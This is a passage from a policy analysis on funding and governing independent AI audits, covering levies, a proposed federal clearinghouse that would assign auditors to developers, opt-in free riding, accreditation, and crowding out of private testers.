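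Philanthropists can pay for work that embarrasses companies and governments, though donors have their own views about which risks matter. Companies and philanthropists can also pool their money. The AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with more than $10 million from four AI developers and several philanthropists. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites it as a precedent because the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, initially ran it. An independent manager keeps donors from choosing who assesses them and lowers the risk that rival companies will break competition law by pooling their resources.

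Volunteers cost very little and bring knowledge that a small organisation couldn't hire. But nobody can require them to fix a scorer by a deadline, so volunteer work is better for adding tests than for supporting a hospital that depends on a test.

A levy is the strongest defence against free riding because payment is compulsory. The US already funds oversight of financial auditors this way. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and required companies with publicly traded shares to fund it, mostly in proportion to their market value. A company that dislikes one of the board's decisions can't respond by paying less, but it can still lobby to weaken the board. A badly designed levy could also be a heavy burden on small developers.

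The California Legislature (2025) considered a bill to create a public register of AI auditors and cap enrolment fees at the reasonable cost of running the register. The cap would keep the state from profiting by admitting more auditors, but it would leave no fee revenue to pay for tests.

### A clearinghouse between developers and auditors

On 28 September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a US federal body that would act as an intermediary between AI developers and the firms that audit them. According to the proposal, the public currently has to rely on tests that companies run themselves or on outside assessors that companies choose.

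The proposed clearinghouse would change this in four ways:

1. It would give the government direct oversight of AI auditing firms.
2. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards.
3. It would collect fees from developers that opt in, and use the money to help new auditing firms enter the market.
4. It would decide which auditor examines which developer.

The last step matters most for independence. If an auditor has ten clients paying equal fees and one replaces it for reporting a serious fault, it loses a tenth of its income. Under the clearinghouse, the client couldn't replace the auditor with a friendlier firm. The clearinghouse goes further than the American system for financial audits, in which an independent board oversees the auditors but companies still choose and pay them.

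The proposal gives auditing to private firms partly for legal reasons. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own expertise, so an agency that tested AI directly would be more open to political pressure. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, and a government that wanted to protect a favoured company could try to influence which auditor that company got. Choosing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms, and publishing a record of each draw, would make this harder.

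Meanwhile, Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that AI companies had agreed to engage external safety auditors by the end of the month. That is much faster than Congress could create a clearinghouse, but it leaves the hiring to the companies. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the agreement needs rules for auditors because careless audit firms could otherwise undercut careful ones. The auditor has a commercial interest in such rules, but the reasoning is sound. If a thorough audit takes 500 hours and a superficial one takes 50, and both produce a similar letter, a developer that only wants the letter will choose the cheaper audit.

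Accreditation could fix this if the standards are good. Poor standards would give every accredited firm a reason to do the minimum and let developers point to official approval when something goes wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

### Would developers opt in?

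A developer that stays out of an opt-in scheme saves the fee, and how much it could free ride depends on what the fees pay for. It couldn't claim to have had an independently assigned audit. But it could hire auditors the scheme had helped to train, use any tests the clearinghouse published, and benefit if the scheme made customers trust AI products in general. Opt-in fees are therefore a more promising way to fund audits than to fund open test suites.

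Each departure could also encourage others. If six developers equally shared the clearinghouse's fixed costs of $12 million a year, each would pay $2 million. If two left, the other four would each pay $3 million and have a stronger reason to leave too. The developers with the most to hide would probably be among the first to leave, or would never join.

The threat of developers leaving could damage independence even if none left, because each of the six pays a sixth of the fixed costs. An auditor assigned by the clearinghouse might not fear losing a client, but the clearinghouse would fear losing a member. Developers would then have influence over the clearinghouse, which accredits and assigns auditors, instead of over the auditor directly. Requiring members to commit to several years of fees, payable even if they withdraw, would weaken this influence but make developers more reluctant to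 join.

An opt-in scheme can still work if staying out costs developers a lot of money. techUK reports that investors ask for assurance evidence before investing, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and some buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. If a hospital would only buy from developers that had passed through the clearinghouse, a developer could lose far more than $2 million by refusing to join. Government buyers could create this demand without a new levy. A developer that sells nothing to hospitals or governments, though, might join only if the law required it.

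Stan reports that California passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Certification helps developers find a competent verifier, but it doesn't settle who chooses and pays the verifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. A developer could face several of these schemes at once, and if each had its own fee and audit, the duplication that shared testing is supposed to reduce would return.

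### Whether public money would drive out private testers

A firm that sells a test for $20,000 will struggle if a public body starts giving away an equivalent one. It may cut staff or stop investing in better tests, and the country could end up with fewer testers. Britain's centre spends £2.6 million a year, about 0.3 percent of the £1.01 billion that assurance firms contributed in 2024. That is too little to have this effect across the whole market, but it could easily ruin a small firm with one product.

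The risk depends on what the public body provides. Free questions, software and formats lower every tester's costs. On the earlier figures, a firm that needed 100 hours to build a test for a client could adapt the shared suite in 40. It could charge less and serve more clients, or spend the 60 hours saved on questions specific to the client. A free testing service would compete directly with private testers for clients. Singapore's sandbox avoids this by introducing deployers to private testers and letting the testers charge.

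The clearinghouse would also buy its audits from private firms, which would probably enlarge the market. But it could favour firms that are good at getting accredited. If accreditation took a year and cost $300,000, a three-person team of excellent security researchers could not afford it, though a large consulting company could. The plan to support new entrants could help, particularly if it paid accreditation costs in advance.

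Grant-makers can try to avoid funding work that would have happened anyway. When DSIT announced the AISI Challenge Fund in 2025, it gave priority to ideas that nobody would carry out without the grant. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because every applicant has a reason to claim that their project depends on public money. A funder could check what rejected applicants did next. If most found money elsewhere and finished the work, the grants probably replaced a good deal of private funding.
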